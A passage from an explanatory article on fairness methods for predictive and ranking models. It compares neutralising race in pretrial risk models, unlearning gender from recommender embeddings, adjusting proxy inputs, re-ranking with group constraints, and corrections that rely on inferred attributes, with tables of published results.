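| Race included | 4% if white, 37% if Black | 58% if white, 91% if Black | 20% | 80% |
| Race deleted | 11% | 82% | 32% | 67% |
| Trained with race, then neutralised | 20% | 74% | 37% | 64% |
| Trained on white people only | 0% | 67% | 20% | 53% |

Neutralising race narrows the gap between the averages from 35 points to 27 but does not change the order of the scores, because people with a record score higher than people without one in each of the last three rows. Neutralising an attribute can therefore correct a price or a probability without changing a ranking. It changes a ranking only if it alters the relative weights of several inputs or reduces a weight to zero.

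The variant is meant for data that are less reliable for one group, for instance because biased policing has made Black people's records less informative about their behaviour. Somebody has to choose the reference group, and that choice affects the result. Here the gap is 33 points, almost as wide as after deletion.

Yang and Dobbie also simulated release decisions for 264,379 Black and white men whom New York City had charged and released before trial. With the other inputs held equal, being Black raised the predicted risk of missing court by 3.5 percentage points. These are the results if the city released the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk:

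| Model | Black share of those released | Share who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Trained with race, then neutralised | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained on white people only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Deleting race achieves about 87% of the change that neutralising it does, because race had a modest effect and the other inputs reproduced only a little of it. Yang and Dobbie estimate that, across the city over about five years, neutralising race instead of deleting it would still have released about 3,500 more Black defendants and led to 76 more missed court dates. Because the total number released is fixed, about 3,500 fewer white defendants would have gone free. The simulation uses only people whom judges had released, so it can't show how the people they detained would have behaved.

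The method works less well when another input is almost a copy of the attribute. If one of the two identical inputs in Tschantz's ridge regression example were the attribute, setting it to a constant would leave half of its effect in the other input. A feed with long behavioural histories could have the same problem, because training may assign part of gender's effect to the history even when gender is an input.

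In 2020, Yang and Dobbie knew of no system that used either of their methods, and they attributed this to a belief that the law forbids any use of race. Prince and Schwarcz list models that isolate the predictive power of permitted inputs as a possible remedy for proxy discrimination. But Yang and Dobbie quote them as writing that the process itself "explicitly discriminates" by group to prevent the effects of discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reply that race affects only the estimation of the weights, and that no decision about a person depends on that person's race. They compare this with the census, which collects data on race without treating anyone differently because of it.

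### Removing an attribute from embeddings

A recommender often holds information about gender in its embeddings rather than in a field that an engineer could neutralise. Attribute unlearning tries to change the embeddings so that they no longer reveal the attribute. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) credits Ganhör and colleagues with the first attempt at this in recommenders. Their 2022 method trains an adversary to predict gender from each user's embedding, while training the recommender to adjust the embeddings so that its recommendations are good and the adversary's predictions fail.

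Adversarial training requires the operator to train the recommender again. Later methods edit the embeddings of a finished one. D2DFR, for example, moves the embeddings of different groups until their distributions match. Yu and colleagues' own method, LEGO, has two steps:

1. For each attribute, it makes a separate copy of the user embeddings and changes the copy to minimise its mutual information with that attribute. No copy may move further than a set distance from the original, which limits the damage to recommendations.
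2. It combines the copies into one weighted average and chooses the weights that minimise the remaining information about all the attributes.

If the operator later needs to protect another attribute, only that attribute needs a new copy before the weights are recalculated.

Yu and colleagues tested these methods on three kinds of recommender. The next table gives their results for gender in MovieLens-1M, a film ratings dataset. The first figure in each cell is the balanced accuracy of a classifier that infers gender from the embeddings, where 50% is chance. The second is NDCG@10, in percent, which measures how well the top ten recommendations match what users went on to choose. AdvX extends Ganhör and colleagues' adversarial training to several attributes.

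| Method | NCF | LightGCN | MultVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 76.1 / 4.1 | 71.3 / 4.6 | 72.1 / 4.4 |
| Random noise | 55.3 / 1.0 | 66.3 / 1.5 | 68.5 / 3.7 |
| AdvX | 55.2 / 4.3 | 64.2 / 2.2 | 63.7 / 2.4 |
| D2DFR | 51.3 / 4.2 | 49.0 / 3.0 | 47.9 / 4.0 |
| LEGO | 47.5 / 4.0 | 51.2 / 4.5 | 53.2 / 4.4 |

LEGO brings the classifier's accuracy close to chance with almost no loss of recommendation quality. Adversarial training doesn't reduce quality with NCF, but it reduces it by about half with the other two recommenders, where it also leaves gender fairly easy to infer. Averaged over all datasets and attributes, LEGO reduces the classifier's accuracy by 24% and recommendation quality by 3%, both relative to the original. D2DFR reduces them by 21% and 6%, and AdvX by 18% and 30%.

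Removing several attributes is harder than removing one, because an edit that hides age can bring back information about gender. D2DFR removes attributes one after another. It reduces the classifier's accuracy by an average of 25% for one attribute and 14% for three.

The results are weaker on data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, where the classifier could infer little to begin with. With NCF, LEGO reduced the classifier's accuracy for one user feature from 14.9% to 14.4%. When LEGO removed two features from MultVAE, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 24% to 23%, while recommendation quality fell by a third.

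These tests measure privacy better than fairness. They show what one kind of classifier can infer from the embeddings, though a more flexible one might infer more. They don't test whether men and women now receive similar recommendations. The quality measure also favours the old system, because it scores a recommender on how well it predicts choices that users made under that system. A recommender that stopped steering women towards true crime could therefore score lower.

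### Adjusting one input

Sharma, who works for the lending marketplace Upstart, proposes adjusting an input that fails the distributional proxy test instead of deleting it. For example, the length of a borrower's credit history helps predict repayment, but a very long history reveals that the borrower is old. A lender could cap the value at a level that many younger borrowers also reach.

Sharma automates this by training a second model, g, which calculates a correction for each person from their other inputs:

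adjusted input = original input + g(other inputs)

Training minimises the square of the highest group share in any region of the adjusted input, plus λ times the average squared correction. A lower λ allows larger corrections. The lender needs data on group membership to train g, but not to score applicants.

In simulated data, every flagged input passed the test after adjustment. When the input was a strong predictor, adjusting it preserved 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost. Sharma also adjusted education in a model that uses Californian census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In that data, low education had revealed membership of the category "some other race".

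| Version of the education input | Highest group share in any region | Gain in AUC over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 0.010 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24% | 0.009 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16% | 0.008 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14% | 0.005 |
| Random noise added | 26% | 0.001 |
| Deleted | 11% | 0 |

The adjustment clearly works better than noise, though deleting education would have lowered the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887.

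A more serious limitation is that g calculates its correction from the other inputs, which the model still receives. A flexible enough model could learn the correction and subtract it, restoring the original value exactly. The method also depends on those inputs containing information about the group, because g could not target its corrections without it. The adjustment limits only what the adjusted input reveals by itself. It may be useful to a lender that wants evidence that no single input identifies a group, but it doesn't stop a model from combining inputs into a proxy for the group.

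### Constraints on the ranked list

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and reorder its results. DetConstSort, a method that LinkedIn engineers published in 2019, requires the first k places to include at least p × k members of each group, rounded down, where p is the group's target share. If women are 40% of the candidates and their target share is the same, the list must include a woman by third place, two by fifth, three by eighth and four by tenth. Within these limits, the method keeps the order as close to the model's scores as it can.

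In Singh and Joachims's example of six job applicants, sorting by score put three men above three women whose scores were almost as high. DetConstSort with equal targets for men and women would alternate the two groups. The women's average exposure would rise from 0.39 to 0.47, and the men's would fall from 0.71 to 0.63. Women would still get 25% less exposure than men because a man always comes first.

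A constraint on exposure itself would remove this difference. The site could show half of its visitors a list that starts with a woman, which would give both groups an average exposure of 0.55. Total relevance, with each applicant weighted by the attention their position gets, would fall by only about 0.4%. The loss would be larger if the scores were further apart.

Other methods apply the constraint during training. DELTR adds a penalty to the model's objective when the disadvantaged group gets less exposure, and the operator sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy. Meta's Variance Reduction System changes ad bids for a similar purpose.

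Re-ranking keeps the model's order within each group, so it leaves some effects of proxies in place. If a model marks down résumés that mention women's clubs, a re-ranker can move women up as a group, but women who mention such clubs will still rank below women with otherwise similar résumés who don't.

### When the operator has to guess the attribute

A re-ranker needs each candidate's group, which many operators don't know. In *Hidden or Inferred*, Olulana, Cachel and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a company has candidates' sex in its training data but must guess it for new candidates. They compared seven strategies that combined ordinary ranking, DELTR and DetConstSort. They introduced errors into the guesses at controlled rates, then repeated the comparison on three real datasets, using commercial services to infer sex from names.

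Guessing candidates' sex was better than ignoring it as long as no more than about 10% of the guesses were wrong. With more errors, methods that build fairness into training could increase bias. Re-ranking was more robust, although an earlier study had found that DetConstSort, a re-ranking method, also performs poorly with inaccurate data. An ordinary model that used sex as an input became fairer when the guesses were wrong, because it scored some members of the disadvantaged group as members of the other. One strategy, proposed by Pope and Sydnor, trains the model with sex as an input and then gives every candidate the same value for it. This avoids guesses, so its scores do not change with the error rate.

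A fairness correction can fail even when carried out perfectly if it relies on guesses about people's attributes. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) report in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that replacing the true attribute with an estimate generally fails to achieve fairness. The outcome can be independent of the guessed attribute and still depend on the true one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 100 interviews, a biased model scores every man above every woman, and a tool guesses gender from first names with 80% accuracy for both. If the company interviews the 50 highest-scoring people in each guessed group, 70 men and 30 women get interviews.

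| Guessed group | Men applying | Women applying | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Men | 80 | 20 | 50 | 0 |

The company records a 50–50 split, but 70 of the people it interviews are men. If the tool were 90% accurate, 60 would be men. The company could get an even split by giving 70 interviews to people it guesses are women and 30 to people it guesses are men. To work out those numbers, it would need to know how often the tool is wrong and how the errors relate to the scores.

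Generali Lince and colleagues offer a method that uses probabilities instead of guesses. For each person, it calculates the ordinary prediction h and a number d that measures how strongly the person's inputs point to one of two groups:

d = P(S = 1 | X) / P(S = 1) − P(S = 0 | X) / P(S = 0)

The method pairs people for whom d is positive with people for whom it is negative, then moves their predictions towards each other. In one version, every prediction moves part of the way, in proportion to the size of d. With a fairness weight λ of 1 and d values of 1.5 and −0.5, predictions of 60 and 40 become 50 and about 43. In the other version, a pair either gets the same prediction or keeps its original ones, depending on how much matching them would reduce accuracy.

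On data about law students and crime in American communities, the method matched or beat competing methods. It handles only two groups and is designed only to equalize the distributions of predictions between them. The operator still needs some people's true attributes to estimate the probabilities.

*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to make predictions depend less on traits such as gender, country or reputation, without using data on those traits. The researchers predict whether other users will find an answer on the Stack Exchange websites helpful. They use the "About Me" text on each answerer's profile in place of data on the traits. They turn the answers and profiles into lists of numbers, find the directions in which the two vary together most strongly, and delete those directions from the answers' numbers. In some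 tests, this left smaller differences between groups than deleting directions based on the actual traits, sometimes with lower accuracy.

The method works only if profiles reveal the same traits as answers do, and it can miss combinations like the French and German example, where no single direction reveals anything. The evidence on gender is also indirect, because Shao and colleagues measured the result using gender inferred from authors' display names.

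### The objection from hair length

Several of these methods use a protected attribute in training to equalise outcomes, then withhold it when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley objected in 2018 that such a model has to use other inputs to tell the groups apart. In their simulated hiring data, men had more work experience and women had longer hair. A model that had to hire men and women at similar rates without gender as an input gave weight to hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom a model based on experience would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom that model would have rejected.

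The example of 200 applicants has the same flaw once the company corrects its figures. The company gives 70 interviews to applicants it guesses are women and 30 to those it guesses are men, which results in interviews for 50 men and 50 women. But it interviews all 20 men whose names look female and none of the 20 women whose names look male. Generali Lince and colleagues cite a proof that the most accurate predictor with equal distributions implicitly infers the missing attribute. Their own method moves a person's prediction further the more typical that person's inputs are of one group.

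Lipton and colleagues conclude that an employer who wants equal hiring rates should use gender openly, for example by setting separate cut-offs for men and women. This would select the best-qualified people within each group and ignore hair.

The main objection to separate cut-offs is legal. Yang and Dobbie agree that they make sense statistically but doubt that American courts would allow them. They point to a 2009 Supreme Court ruling against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate would have been immediately eligible for promotion. Yang and Dobbie also cite Harned and Wallach, who defend using an attribute only in training as a middle ground, comparable to audits that the law already accepts. This defence may protect the employer, but it doesn't address the harm to the short-haired woman who loses the job.

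Another option is to give up the aim of equal hiring rates. The employer can train the model with gender as an input, then set gender to the same value for every applicant when scoring them. Hair length gets no weight in this model because it predicts nothing beyond what gender does. The employer will still hire more men if men have more experience.
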